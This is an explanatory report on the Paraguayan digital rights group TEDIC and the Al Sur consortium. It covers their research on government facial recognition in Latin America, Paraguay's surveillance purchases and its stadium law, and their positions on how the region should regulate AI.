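# TEDIC, the Al Sur consortium and their regional work on AI and surveillance in Latin America

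## What are TEDIC and Al Sur, and how do they work together?

TEDIC is a non-profit organisation in Asunción, Paraguay, that defends human rights on the internet. It belongs to Al Sur (also written AlSur), a consortium of Latin American civil society and academic organisations that work on the same subject. Both have published on facial recognition and other government surveillance, and on how states should regulate artificial intelligence. TEDIC does some of this work alone, some through Al Sur and some with other groups. The same few people and organisations are involved in all three, so a reader has to check who signed a text and who wrote it to find out what TEDIC itself did.

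### TEDIC

TEDIC dates from 2012 and has had consultative status at the UN Economic and Social Council since 2018, according to the *Informe conjunto*, a report it wrote for a UN review of Paraguay with Derechos Digitales and the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of internet rights groups. Consultative status lets TEDIC attend the Council's meetings and submit statements. The report gives TEDIC's full name as "Asociación Tecnología y Comunidad" (Technology and Community Association), but in 2019 APC expanded the acronym to "Association of Technology, Education, Development, Research and Communication". Maricarmen Sequera, a co-founder, is TEDIC's executive director.

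When TEDIC joined the Global Network Initiative, where technology companies and rights groups discuss government demands on those companies, Sequera described its work as legal, technical and political analysis of internet governance, along with developing open software and hardware. Its work has since broadened, and TEDIC's *Annual Report* (2025) has chapters on personal data, freedom of expression, cybersecurity, violence against women online, work through digital platforms and artificial intelligence. For that year, TEDIC counted 33 national advocacy actions, 54 international ones, 14 new studies and articles, and 27 workshops on digital security. It does not define an "action", and its international work in 2025 ranged from signing an open letter to writing full reports for UN bodies, so the counts show the breadth of its work better than the effort involved.

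TEDIC spent USD 1,188,794 in 2025. It reports that 90% of its staff are women but doesn't say how many people it employs. It names more than twenty donors, including the European Union, UNESCO, the Open Society Foundation, Privacy International, Alphabet and Meta, but doesn't say how much each gave. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how far TEDIC depends on Alphabet and Meta, which own platforms of the kind it wants governments to regulate.

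In 2025 Paraguay adopted a comprehensive personal data law, Law 7593/2025, after more than ten years of campaigning by a coalition that includes TEDIC. In November 2024, however, President Santiago Peña signed Law 7363/24, which puts new registration and reporting duties on non-profit organisations. Its supporters present it as a transparency measure. TEDIC, APC and Derechos Digitales call it a threat to freedom of association, and say that a senator attacked TEDIC's work during a session of Congress while the law was in dispute. In December 2025 TEDIC joined a constitutional challenge to the law as part of Codehupy, Paraguay's national network of human rights organisations.

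### Al Sur

The Asociación por los Derechos Civiles (ADC) of Buenos Aires, a member of Al Sur, set out the consortium's purpose in a short notice, *AlSur consortium* (August 2020). The notice described eleven organisations that share experience and technical skills, assess public policies and international decisions with effects across the region, and produce research so that they can take a regional position to international forums. This cooperation is meant to benefit each member's local work.

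ADC also mentioned that the consortium had just launched its website, so Al Sur existed by the middle of 2020. ADC gave no founding year, and TEDIC's one-sentence description of the consortium omits both that and the date TEDIC joined. TEDIC was taking part by the spring of 2021 at the latest, when the members gathered material for a regional report on facial recognition.

That report is also the best guide to the membership. The credits name people from ten organisations:

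- Argentina: ADC
- Brazil: Coding Rights, IDEC and InternetLab
- Chile: Derechos Digitales
- Colombia: Fundación Karisma
- Mexico: R3D
- Panama: IPANDETEC
- Paraguay: TEDIC
- Peru: Hiperderecho

Biometric Update, in *NGOs sound alarm over facial recognition systems' lack of transparency*, counted these as ten of Al Sur's eleven members. The eleventh is probably CELE, a centre for the study of freedom of expression at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, since TEDIC's donor list has an entry reading "Open Society Foundation – AL SUR CELE". Al Sur still had eleven members in March 2024, when a speaker introduced it at a UN consultation, according to AlSur's *GDC Stakeholders Consultations* (2024). The ten organisations in the credits are spread unevenly across the region, with three in Brazil and one in Central America.

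Little is public about how Al Sur runs itself. The 2021 report credits one reviewer, Cristin León, under "Al Sur" rather than under a member, so at least one person was working in the consortium's own name. TEDIC has a second donor entry that mentions the consortium, "NED AL SUR", for the National Endowment for Democracy, a grant-making foundation that the US Congress funds. The two entries suggest that donors fund Al Sur's work through grants that its members hold or share, though TEDIC does not explain the arrangement.

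### Who does what

A national organisation can do work in its own country that a regional one would find hard, such as filing access-to-information requests (formal demands for a public body's records under a transparency law), reading local procurement notices, telephoning officials and following a lawsuit for years. But it cannot easily show on its own that a purchase in Asunción belongs to a pattern, or get a hearing at the United Nations as the representative of a region.

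Al Sur's members divided the work on the 2021 report, *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina*. Seven of them, including TEDIC, proposed the method. Researchers at the ten organisations then filled in a standard form for each facial recognition system they found, with questions about suppliers, contracts, legal basis and safeguards. Venturini and Garay wrote the text. Both worked at Derechos Digitales, a member of Al Sur that works on digital rights and has its main office in Santiago de Chile. Reviewers from Derechos Digitales, Fundación Karisma and Al Sur itself read the text, and the consortium published it.

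The standard forms make the nine countries comparable, but they also leave the argument of the finished text largely to its drafters. Sequera is listed among the people who collected the data, so TEDIC probably supplied material, but the listing is weak evidence that any particular sentence came from TEDIC.

Members also take turns speaking for the group, as they did on the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on principles for digital technology. Derechos Digitales posted *Al Sur's Submission to the Global Digital Compact* on its website in May 2023. In March 2024, Paloma Lara-Castro, also of Derechos Digitales, delivered a statement for the consortium at a consultation on the text. That September, TEDIC represented Al Sur when governments met in New York to adopt the Compact, according to TEDIC's *International advocacy of the project Informed and Resilient*. There it argued that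 digital rules affect the Global South differently and that drafters who ignore this could deepen inequality.

In a smaller case, NETmundial+10, several members acted together without the whole consortium. Participants at the first NETmundial, a 2014 meeting in São Paulo, had agreed on ten principles for internet governance, the processes by which governments, companies, engineers and civil society settle how the internet should run. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, organised a second meeting on 29 and 30 April 2024. The organisers held an online consultation from 1 to 15 April. According to the final report (NETmundial+10, 2024), participants rated their agreement with a series of statements, ranked guidelines by importance and answered open questions, in some cases by proposing wording for the final text. The organisers then based a draft on the answers for the meeting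 to refine.

TEDIC contributed to the consultation through Al Sur, with four other Latin American organisations. Its account does not name the four or separate TEDIC's ideas from theirs. CGI.br (2024) counted 154 contributions, including 62 from civil society, 30 from academia and only ten from governments. The meeting ended with a non-binding statement that reaffirmed the principles of 2014 and added guidelines for putting them into practice. TEDIC judged the outcome "very positive", and it may have been, but with so many contributions there is no way to credit a particular line to the five organisations, let alone to one of them. The episode shows only that, through the consortium, a Paraguayan organisation took part in a regional contribution to a global meeting.

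### Three kinds of work

An Al Sur report is a study that the consortium publishes in its own name, whether or not every member worked on it. Examples include the 2021 report on facial recognition and a later one on AI regulation. TEDIC may have done much, little or none of the work on a given report, and readers can tell how much only from the credits.

A joint submission is a text that several organisations send to an official body, and it isn't necessarily Al Sur's work just because members of the consortium took part. TEDIC, APC and Derechos Digitales, for example, wrote a report for the UN review of Paraguay. Two of the three belong to Al Sur, and the report covers a subject Al Sur works on, but the consortium did not sign it. A larger text from 2025 also shouldn't be assumed to be Al Sur's. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, the body of the Organization of American States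 that holds hearings and receives petitions against states, had asked civil society for recommendations after a hearing on artificial intelligence. Derechos Digitales led the drafting, and 17 organisations took part, including TEDIC, which is more than the number of members Al Sur had at its last public count.

TEDIC's own studies and lawsuits make up the rest. Since 2017, TEDIC has examined what Paraguay's internet providers do with their customers' data, using a method adapted from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group. The fourth edition of the study covered the five companies with more than 15,000 customers. None disclosed whether the government had asked for customer data, and two, Copaco and Vox, had changed almost nothing in seven years. TEDIC has also spent years in court trying to make the state release information about its facial recognition cameras, and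 a petition against Paraguay at the Inter-American Commission followed in 2026.

Some work does not fit neatly into these categories. For example, TEDIC and Derechos Digitales together studied EmpleaPY, a tool that Paraguay's labour ministry uses to partly automate matching people to jobs. Both organisations are members of Al Sur, but that does not make the study an Al Sur report.

### How facial recognition works

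Facial recognition software compares an image of a face with stored images to check or find a person's identity. Systems differ a good deal, but Venturini and Garay list three parts that all of them need: a way to capture images, software that analyses them, and a database of faces for comparison. Police use the software on people who have not consented to it. According to INCLO (2024), an international network of civil liberties organisations, the software first locates faces in a photograph or video stream. It then works out each face's distinctive features and looks for a match in a database or on a watchlist, which may include pictures from police files.

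Each part can fail. The image may be too small or too dark, or may miss the points of the face that the software measures. The developers may have trained the software on unsuitable examples, or the stored record may be wrong. Someone also has to decide how alike two faces must be before the system reports a match. Requiring a closer likeness reduces false matches but misses more people who are on the list. Venturini and Garay add that errors are more frequent for women, people with dark skin and trans people.

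The risks of facial recognition errors depend on how the system is used. When a person claims an identity, for instance to collect a welfare payment, the software compares their face with one stored picture. The main risk is a wrong refusal, which can cut someone off from money or a service they are legally entitled to. When a camera searches a crowd, the software compares every face with every picture on a list, so even a small error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. If 50,000 people pass the camera and the list holds 1,000 faces, it makes 50 million comparisons and raises an average of 50 false alarms, even if nobody on the list was there.

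A false alarm can seriously harm a person if the police trust it. Derechos Digitales describes the case of a man in Argentina, Ibarrola, who kept insisting in custody that there had to be a mistake. The authorities corrected the mistake six days later, during his transfer to a provincial prison.

Face measurements are biometric data, which means they describe the body and can identify a person, like fingerprints or iris patterns. Facial recognition is less precise than fingerprint or iris reading, but it needs no physical contact, so an operator can use it on a whole street without people there knowing. If face measurements leak, people can't change their faces as they would a password.

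For this reason both TEDIC and Al Sur keep asking what a government checked before it installed a system. A privacy impact assessment covers the risks that a system creates for people by using their personal data. A human rights impact assessment is broader. Venturini and Garay define it as a process to identify, understand, evaluate and address the harm that an activity or public policy may do to people's enjoyment of their rights. For a camera network, it would cover wrongful arrest, discrimination and the effect on people who want to join a protest, as well as how the images are handled. The assessment is most useful before the purchase, while the authority can still change the design or decide not to buy.

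## What did the regional study of facial recognition find, and what did TEDIC add?

In April and May 2021, researchers from ten Al Sur organisations searched nine Latin American countries for facial recognition systems that governments were using, testing or preparing, and found 38. That count is more than five years old and governments have kept buying systems, so it is out of date. TEDIC has since published three studies with more recent information on Paraguay.

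### The regional count

The researchers filled in their standard forms using access-to-information requests, interviews with officials and companies, keyword searches of news sites and procurement portals, and questions to local activists and journalists. They covered only systems that were part of a public policy, which left out those in shops, shopping centres and private banks. TEDIC helped design the method and collect the data. The National Endowment for Democracy paid for the research, according to Al Sur's project website.

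Of the 38 systems, 22 were active, eight were in preparation, three were pilots and five had ended. Only seven dated from before 2018. Chile had ten, Brazil six, Colombia five and Argentina four. Costa Rica, Mexico, Panama and Paraguay had three each, and Peru had one. Thirty-one of the systems monitored public spaces, and ten controlled access to welfare benefits and other economic, social or cultural rights.

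The researchers could cite a legal basis for only 14 systems. Most of the rules they cited covered something else, such as ordinary video cameras or fare evasion, and officials interpreted them broadly to include face matching. Venturini and Garay credit three systems with some form of audit, but the evidence for this is weak. In Bogotá, the mayor had announced that outsiders might eventually audit Ágata, the city's data agency. A university had supervised the equipment of another Bogotá system, SIVIT, on the TransMilenio bus network. In Buenos Aires, a law created a committee of legislators to follow video surveillance. Venturini and Garay report no error rate for any of the three.

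Courts stopped two of the five systems that had ended, both in the São Paulo metro. One of these read passengers' emotions as well as their faces. IDEC, a consumer institute that belongs to Al Sur, led the case against it, and the court awarded 100,000 reais in collective damages. The other three ended without court intervention. Chile never launched a scheme against fare evasion on Santiago's buses and Valparaíso's metro. After faults and security problems, it also withdrew an app that issued logins for state services. Bogotá signed a contract worth about $3.1 million for SIVIT, but the system never worked because there was no database of photographs to compare faces with.

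Local companies held many of the contracts but generally had not developed the software. The French company IDEMIA was present in at least four countries. In Mexico, the state of Coahuila gave the Chinese company Dahua a contract worth about $29 million without a tender, for 300 cameras in 11 cities. The United States had sanctioned Dahua in 2019 over its part in the persecution of Muslims in Xinjiang. China itself paid the $9.3 million for Huawei's system in Panama. In Lima, a company installed cameras in return for district governments' help in laying its telecommunications networks. Gifts and swaps like these can bypass a public tender, leaving researchers without the documents it would produce. In Chile, public bodies answered so slowly that the researchers could name suppliers for only one of ten systems.

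The three Paraguayan systems all belonged to the security services, and two national companies supplied them:

- **Cameras in streets and squares.** Tecnología, Seguridad y Vigilancia del Paraguay (TSV) won a tender worth $3 million. The system covered Asunción, Encarnación, San Ignacio, Caaguazú, Coronel Oviedo and Ciudad del Este.
- **Face matching for the police fingerprint database, AFIS.** Asunción Comunicaciones received about $1.68 million in 2017 and $1.81 million in 2019 for work that included software licences for faces and for mobile devices.
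- **A pilot at a sports event in 2019.** Asunción Comunicaciones also won this contract, worth about $1.64 million. The interior ministry led the pilot, with the police and the Paraguayan Football Association.

### How much weight the count can bear

Venturini and Garay warn that their list is not exhaustive, and some of their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives the total as 40 instead of 38. Another mentions only one system with a prior study of its impact on rights, but the conclusion gives the number as two. These inconsistencies hardly affect the argument, since by either count almost no government had studied that impact in advance.

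The comparison between countries is weaker, and it doesn't establish that Chileans were the most watched people in the region. Brazil has about ten times Chile's population but fewer systems on the list, possibly because Derechos Digitales is based in Chile and knew better where to look there. The entries also vary in scale. Argentina's federal biometric database counts as one system, and so do the cameras at a single year's St John's festival in the Brazilian city of Campina Grande.

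The study documents purchases and missing safeguards. It does not measure how accurate the systems were or whether crime fell, and its evidence of harm comes from individual cases. It cites at least two false matches in Buenos Aires and a Brazilian finding that 90% of 151 people arrested through facial recognition were of African descent. The Brazilian figure does not show how many of the arrests were mistakes, or whether the police's list of wanted people was already skewed before the software used it.

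The missing error rates matter because false alarms in a crowd can outnumber correct ones. Take a hypothetical football match with 40,000 spectators, ten of whom are under a stadium ban. Suppose the software spots nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other spectators. It then raises nine correct alerts and about 40 false ones, so a guard who acts on an alert stops the wrong person about four times out of five. This happens because banned fans are very rare in the crowd, not because the software is especially bad.

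*Biometric Surveillance* (Bogado Rodas, 2026) recounts a similar case at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where the police system produced 2,470 possible matches, 2,297 of them wrong. That is 93% of the alerts, not 93% of the faces that the cameras scanned. The regional study gives no comparable figure for any Latin American system, though that figure would help a police chief most in judging how useful the cameras are.

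### What Paraguay bought

TEDIC's national study covered only Paraguay, in much more depth. Galeano, Paciello and Gómez Berniga (2024), in *Con mi cara no* ("Not with my face"), searched procurement records and sent more than 40 information requests to 35 public institutions. Their table lists six that acknowledged having facial recognition: the ports authority, the migration directorate, the civil aviation directorate, the Senate, the regional government of Itapúa and the municipality of Paraguarí. TEDIC's English summary, *Not with my face*, gives 13, but it seems to add seven institutions that reported only cameras connected to the police emergency system, so six is the safer figure. None of the six appears among Paraguay's three systems in the regional study, so either they bought the technology later or the 2021 search missed them.

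TEDIC had already studied border surveillance in 2023 with the Brazilian organisation Data Privacy Brasil. They examined whether two programmes where Brazil, Argentina and Paraguay meet served their stated purposes: Muralha Inteligente ("smart wall") in Brazil, and SMARF, an automated facial recognition system for migration control in Paraguay. According to TEDIC's *Artificial intelligence and human rights*, the main finding was how little the authorities disclosed about how the systems worked. That account gives no error rates or numbers of people stopped, so it is better evidence of secrecy than of how effective the programmes were.

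Paraguay's police announced 154 new street cameras in 2018, 44 of them with facial recognition. In April 2024, after TEDIC won an appeal in court, the police reported 1,641 cameras of all kinds, and the entries for facial recognition add up to 48. The number of dedicated cameras on the police's lists has therefore barely changed since 2018, although Galeano and colleagues describe a clear increase in facial recognition equipment. The software did grow, and it can also analyse pictures from ordinary cameras, though less reliably when the resolution is low, so a count of cameras is a poor measure of how many places the police can search for a face.

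Much of the money came from Paraguay's Universal Service Fund, created by a 1995 law, which collects money from telecommunications operators to subsidise service in places that lack it. CONATEL, the telecommunications regulator, runs the fund and used it from 2018 to 2022 for seven contracts that equipped the police emergency system with cameras, facial recognition software or systems compatible with that software.

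| Year | Main purchase | Contractor | Guaraníes (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cameras for five cities, including ten for faces | TSV | 18.70 |
| 2019 | Emergency-call system, able to take in facial recognition data | TSV | 7.97 |
| 2020 | 50 movable cameras and three for faces, Asunción area | Proseco | 7.90 |
| 2021 | Emergency centre with 20 cameras, Villarrica | TSV | 7.99 |
| 2021 | 15 cameras and one facial recognition licence, Horqueta | TSV | Not available |
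| 2022 | Emergency centre with facial recognition software, Central department | TSV | 13.00 |
| 2022 | Facial recognition server and software, San Lorenzo | TSV | 1.99 |

The known contract amounts total 57.55 billion guaraníes, or about $7.8 million at the exchange rate Galeano and colleagues use. They attribute the whole sum to TSV, but it includes Proseco's contract, and TSV's share is about 49.65 billion. The 2018 contract covers five of the six cities in the $3 million street system described in the regional study, so the two are probably the same purchase, and adding them together could count it twice.

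The government also made purchases outside the fund. In 2022 the interior ministry spent 22.46 billion guaraníes on equipment for the emergency system, including facial recognition software from the Israeli company Corsight. The ministry filed the tender under office and computing equipment instead of security, and its title did not mention cameras or faces. The researchers found it only after they stopped using the obvious search terms.

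TEDIC calls the use of the fund a diversion of public money. Whether or not a court would find the purchases legal, it is hard to see how face-matching software brings anyone telephone or internet service. CONATEL, the regulator, has a partial answer, because in 2002 it changed its rules so that the fund could buy goods and services directly for emergency services. But it justified the change by citing an agreement with the interior ministry for a "limited", one-time provision, and the purchases became routine. In 2023, only 2,055 of some 8,900 schools had an internet connection through the government.

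### What the cameras achieved

TEDIC asked the police how many arrests the technology had led to. The police instead gave the number of alerts, which was 137 from November 2019 to August 2023. Of these, 110 came in the first five months and 27 in the next 41 months, with only one in 2023.

Galeano and colleagues divide 28.59 billion guaraníes by 137 alerts to get a cost of about 209 million guaraníes, or some $28,000, per alert. This isn't a fair price for facial recognition, because the total includes the full value of three contracts that also paid for many ordinary cameras, and leaves out other contracts that included face-matching software. The fall in alerts is more informative, though it has several possible causes. During the pandemic, fewer people were on the streets and many wore masks, and by late 2022 only about half of the police's cameras worked. The record suggests that the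 system performed poorly as Paraguay ran it, but it doesn't show how a well-maintained one would perform. The police also didn't say how many of the 137 alerts were correct.

The risks are better documented. In 2023 a leak of police files exposed information about children and more than four million cropped images of faces from cameras. In March 2021, during protests over the government's handling of the pandemic, a police spokeswoman said that officers had used camera recordings to identify a group of people who turned up at every day's incidents. The interior minister then asked CONATEL for more cameras, including one in front of the ruling party's headquarters. The episode shows that the police wanted to know who the protesters were, but it does not prove that they ran facial recognition on them, because nearly all the cameras on the resulting list were ordinary movable ones.

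### The stadium law

In June 2024 Paraguay's Congress passed Law 7269/2024 against violence in sport. The law requires video surveillance with facial recognition at high-risk events and creates a national registry connected to the police database. A 2025 decree requires people to provide biometric data to buy a ticket and to enter the stadium. TEDIC's *Surveillance, censorship and punishment* objects that the law collects data from everyone who attends, whether or not they have ever been violent.

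Bogado Rodas found that the National Sports Secretariat signed a sponsorship agreement with the technology company ITTI in October 2023, while the law was still a bill in Congress. The agreement, worth $1.73 million over four years, covered databases of users, profiles of spectators and cameras that verify fans' identities. One clause states that the transactions need no additional consent, and another describes the information as ITTI's property. ITTI belongs to Grupo Vázquez, which also controls the company that sells tickets for the football association's matches. TEDIC also sees a potential conflict of interest because, it says, the country's president holds shares in the group.

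It is hard to establish whether any of this was running. TEDIC's summary of the national study mentions facial recognition cameras already in football stadiums. But in January 2026 the police told Bogado Rodas that they had not implemented the technology there, and the sports secretariat said that no regulation required it, although the law and the decree were both in force. ITTI acknowledged her questions but had not answered them when she finished.

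On 19 April 2026, fighting stopped the match between Olimpia and Cerro Porteño, Asunción's two biggest clubs. The next day, the interior ministry announced five measures, including gradually introducing facial recognition at high-risk matches and completing the registry. Bogado Rodas points out that the authorities had proposed such measures before without fully carrying them out.

### Ban it or regulate it

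Governments argue that facial recognition lets the police find wanted people in crowds too large for officers to search by eye. At stadiums, it is meant to keep out banned fans, deter violence and speed up entry. Galeano and colleagues accept that the technology can help identify dangerous fugitives, and the Brazilian club Palmeiras used its stadium system to identify a person who had racially abused others at a match against Cerro Porteño. Uruguay, which has had facial recognition in stadiums since 2017, reported an initial fall in violence. But it has published no figures on the system's performance, and violence persisted enough for the government to create a new directorate for sports security in 2023. Bogado Rodas reports no significant fall in violence in Mexico, which requires fans to register their faces.

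Errors are only part of Venturini and Garay's case. They argue that a camera network that recognises faces can follow anyone's movements, and that people who know this may stay away from a protest or a meeting. Those who object can avoid the cameras only by taking another route. Officers with access to the system could also use it to stalk women. More accurate software would reduce false arrests but make all of these problems worse, because it would also be better at tracking people. This is the strongest reason to prefer a ban to a technical standard.

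Even so, the regional study does not demand a permanent ban. Venturini and Garay cite bans and moratoria elsewhere with approval, and the subtitle calls the technology "perverse", but they close by demanding transparency, public debate and respect for human rights. They accept that specific rules could help if the aim is to prevent harm, but they worry that most attempts at regulation in the region seem designed to approve systems that governments already want.

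TEDIC takes a similar middle position. It called for the immediate suspension of facial recognition until Paraguay had a robust data protection law, while the full study recommends independent audits, narrow purposes and a supervisor who can impose penalties. Europe offers two models of strict regulation. According to Bogado Rodas, the EU's AI Act prohibits remote biometric identification in public places except in narrowly defined cases with a judge's prior approval. Spain's data protection agency objected to compulsory face scans at football grounds, so Spanish clubs must offer another way in.

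Paraguay has now formally met TEDIC's condition. Law 7593/2025 classifies facial data as sensitive and generally requires express consent for its use. But it takes full effect only in 2027, its supervisory authority is not yet fully operational, and it allows public security exceptions provided for in other laws. The government may argue that Law 7269/2024 is such a law. If that argument succeeds, fans will have to provide their facial data to attend a match despite the data protection law.

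## What have Al Sur and TEDIC said about regulating AI, and what reached UNESCO?

Al Sur's main complaint about AI law in Latin America is that legislators react to scandals and borrow foreign rules without first working out what their own country needs. It set this out in *Caminos regulatorios para la IA en América Latina* ("Regulatory paths for AI in Latin America"), a collection of case studies on Brazil, Mexico, Peru and Colombia. TEDIC's best-documented work on the subject is separate from that report and consists of studies of Paraguay and a UNESCO assessment of the country, for which TEDIC's director led the research team.

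### Four countries, four complaints

*A comprehensive analysis by AlSur examines Latin America’s AI regulation efforts*, published by Observacom, describes the Al Sur report. Observacom, a Latin American observatory of media and internet regulation, doesn't give the report's date, authors or research method. The Brazilian case includes a count of bills from 2023, so the report can't be older than that year. Paraguay is not one of the cases, and Observacom's account does not show whether TEDIC worked on the report.

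Al Sur found that Brazilian legislators kept proposing bills on whichever use of AI had just made the news while a comprehensive law was still pending. For example, university students had apparently made fake nude images of fellow students, and legislators introduced at least 25 bills on the issue in 2023 alone. Al Sur also argues that foreign legislation has influenced Brazil's rules in ways that suit "techno-solutionist" projects, which treat social problems as things software can fix.

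The foreign model is usually the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by how much harm they could do. It bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones and leaves most of the rest alone. Al Sur says that Mexico's attempt to copy this approach concentrates on risks that do not exist yet and neglects mass biometric surveillance in the name of national security. The Act restricts live facial recognition by the police, so a faithful copy would deal with part of the problem. But it exempts systems used only for national security, so a country that copied the exemption would leave out the surveillance that worries Al Sur.

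Observacom reports a complaint that Colombia's ethical frameworks for AI are not connected to existing laws, such as those on personal data and copyright. A ministry that uses AI on citizens' records already has duties under data protection law. If the AI framework omits those duties, officials may follow the voluntary guidance and overlook the binding law. In Peru, Al Sur found new institutions to promote the ethical use of technology but little analysis of AI's risks or of what the state should do about them.

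Al Sur also says civil society's effective participation in making AI rules was "null" in Peru, Mexico and Colombia. Observacom cites no record of hearings or rejected submissions to support this claim.

### Too little law or the wrong law?

Observacom presents the problem as a lack of comprehensive regulation, though many rules have been drafted. Gutiérrez and Hurtado (2026), in *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe*, used a database at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá to count 716 binding rules and bills on AI in 23 countries and territories by 3 July 2026. Authorities had approved 113 of them and shelved 165, and 423 were still in progress. Brazil had 212, Mexico 126, Colombia 101 and Peru 73, so Al Sur's four countries account for about 72% of the total. Al Sur's findings may not hold in countries that legislate less on AI, including Paraguay, which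 is not among the five with the most entries.

The number of new instruments never exceeded 38 a year before 2023, then rose to 156 in 2023, 216 in 2024 and 206 in 2025. Gutiérrez calls this a "tsunami" that has not let up, but the database has only 26 new entries for the first half of 2026. Either the pace has slowed sharply or the database is not yet up to date.

The 716 instruments, bills included, cover very different things:

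| What the instrument does | Number |
|---|---|
| Deals with one specific AI issue, for example in criminal or labour law | 268 |
| Covers a wider subject, such as data protection, with a substantial part on AI | 166 |
| Regulates AI in general | 109 |
| Authorises the use of AI in a sector such as health or justice | 91 |
| Mentions AI in passing | 82 |

The first row fits Al Sur's description of piecemeal law. Gutiérrez and Hurtado do not see that as a fault in itself, and Chile's experience partly supports their view. Chile has no general AI law, but Danielle Zaror of the Universidad de Chile says several narrow rules have had an effect. In 2022 the consumer agency told businesses to disclose when customers were dealing with a chatbot or with prices that change automatically, and Zaror saw wide compliance. The Council for Transparency surveyed the state's algorithms and found that some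 allocated social benefits without people knowing or being able to object. The findings led to ways to appeal and ask for an explanation. A 2022 law also lets labour inspectors examine the algorithms of platforms that workers have complained about, but Zaror had not heard of any such inspection.

Peru, by contrast, became the first country in Latin America to pass a law specifically promoting AI, in 2023. The law is a short text of principles without concrete duties. A September 2025 regulation added duties. It prohibits some uses, restricts high-risk ones and leaves the rest to general principles. AI used to hire or dismiss workers counts as high-risk and requires human oversight, record-keeping and algorithmic transparency, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Public bodies must assess the impact of their high-risk systems, but the assessment is optional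 for companies.

Al Sur's complaint that Peru neglected risk is therefore partly out of date, and enforcement is now the weaker point. The lead authority cannot inspect or fine private companies, and the duties take effect in stages between September 2026 and September 2030. Gianfranco Mejía of the Universidad Peruana de Ciencias Aplicadas expects companies to argue that the regulation requires more than the 2023 law allows. By the database's count, Peru has passed nine laws centred on AI, more than any other country in the region, but another would not help much if nobody could enforce it.

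The evidence points more to poorly fitted and weakly enforced laws than to a shortage of laws, but it doesn't show that European ideas caused these problems. According to Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation*, legal experts consulted by the International Bar Association said the EU model fits parts of the region's regulatory culture, especially in data protection and cybersecurity. Countries that already have European-style data laws may also have officials who know how to apply them. In Chile the obstacle is political, since Gutiérrez and Hurtado give the general AI bill, which follows the EU AI Act, little chance of passing.

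The Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in the region, has published a case for "enabling" regulation, meaning rules that help useful systems into service as well as limiting harm. *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* starts from the observation that AI use in the region is at an early stage but accelerating, with examples such as tax compliance in Brazil and digital identity in Colombia. The argument is a serious one, because a small firm or a poor municipality cannot afford the paperwork that a large European company can, and delaying a useful medical or anti-fraud tool does harm that digital rights groups seldom take into account. But Peru's experience is a warning about passing an enabling law first and adding duties later. Its 2023 law was an enabling one, and when officials later drafted duties for companies, Mejía thought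 some of them went beyond what such a law could support.

### What Al Sur asked for

Al Sur set out its own demands in April 2023 in its written submission on the Global Digital Compact. It lists TEDIC and CELE among its members and describes the text, available from Derechos Digitales, as the product of collective meetings and six years of joint work. Al Sur calls for binding regulation of AI because data protection laws, often the main check on abuse, are still immature in most of the region and do not cover every harm.

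Its central demand is a human rights impact assessment before anyone develops, buys or deploys an AI system. Al Sur also wanted outside evaluation throughout a system's life, and for providers to publish who was involved, what data they used, what risks they had found and why a project should continue. It said people affected by a system should have a say in it, offline as well as online, because many lack a good internet connection. Al Sur asked UN bodies to follow the same rules when they buy, fund or build AI.

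Al Sur also argued in the submission that a person's consent should not free a company or government from the basic principles of data protection, such as collecting only the data it needs and using it only for the stated purpose. On that view, if a football fan accepts a face scan to buy a ticket, that consent alone doesn't justify the scan.

TEDIC's influence is visible only in the chapter on internet access, which cites its 2018 article on the facial recognition cameras that Paraguay bought with its Universal Service Fund. Al Sur then recommended supervision and transparency to prevent the misuse of such funds. The chapter on AI draws mostly on research by Derechos Digitales in Chile, Colombia, Brazil and Uruguay.

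AlSur's oral statement of March 2024 covered AI in only a few lines. It kept the earlier calls for monitoring, accountability and wide participation but omitted the most specific demand, impact assessments before deployment. Lack of time may explain the omission, since the speaker also had to cover internet access, online violence and data protection.

In 2025 Al Sur brought the subject to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy. Its programme lists a 90-minute round table on how to advance AI regulation in Latin America despite calls for deregulation and resistance from large technology companies. Participants were to imagine possible futures, draw up a shared roadmap and describe the result in a blog post. The programme names three speakers, Heloisa Massaro, Luis Fernando García and Abdias Zambrano, and does not mention TEDIC. Sequera attended the Forum that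 June but may not have taken part in the session.

Outside Al Sur, TEDIC has pursued one AI issue at the UN, autonomous weapons. Since 2020 it has belonged to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign to ban them. TEDIC says it submitted a statement in 2024, backed by four other Paraguayan organisations, urging strict regulation. That December, Paraguay and 165 other states voted for a General Assembly resolution that opened new talks on these weapons. Because the majority was so large, it is hard to tell whether the campaign affected Paraguay's vote.

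### TEDIC's evidence from Paraguay

An impact assessment might have caught problems with EmpleaPY, the job-matching tool that TEDIC studied with Derechos Digitales. Paraguay's labour ministry developed it with support from the Inter-American Development Bank. TEDIC and Derechos Digitales found that the ministry had introduced it without first analysing data protection, when Paraguay had no comprehensive data protection law. They also criticised the lack of safeguards for jobseekers and the lack of information about the algorithm's criteria.

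These findings are about procedure. TEDIC's summary has no figures on how many people found work through EmpleaPY or whether the tool treated some groups of applicants worse than others. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the tool discriminates. They also can't tell whether it works, which the ministry and the bank should want to know.

TEDIC's objection to Prometea, an Argentine system that drafts judicial rulings, resembles Al Sur's concern about imported laws. In 2019 Paraguay's judiciary began negotiating to bring Prometea to the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, but the talks had produced no result by early 2025. The system's developers designed it for tax enforcement, where the procedure is fairly uniform. TEDIC warned that constitutional cases are very different and called for the judiciary to assess first whether Prometea would reduce delays at all.

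TEDIC also ran the Paraguayan chapter of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares how countries govern AI. Sequera coordinated it, assisted by Antonia Bogado. TEDIC's *Artificial Intelligence in Paraguay* reports that the country scored 6.33 out of 100 but still ranked 84th of 138 countries. It scored zero for government frameworks, which TEDIC links to the lack of a data protection law. The index mainly measures what a state has put in place to govern AI, so it cannot show how much harm AI has done in Paraguay.

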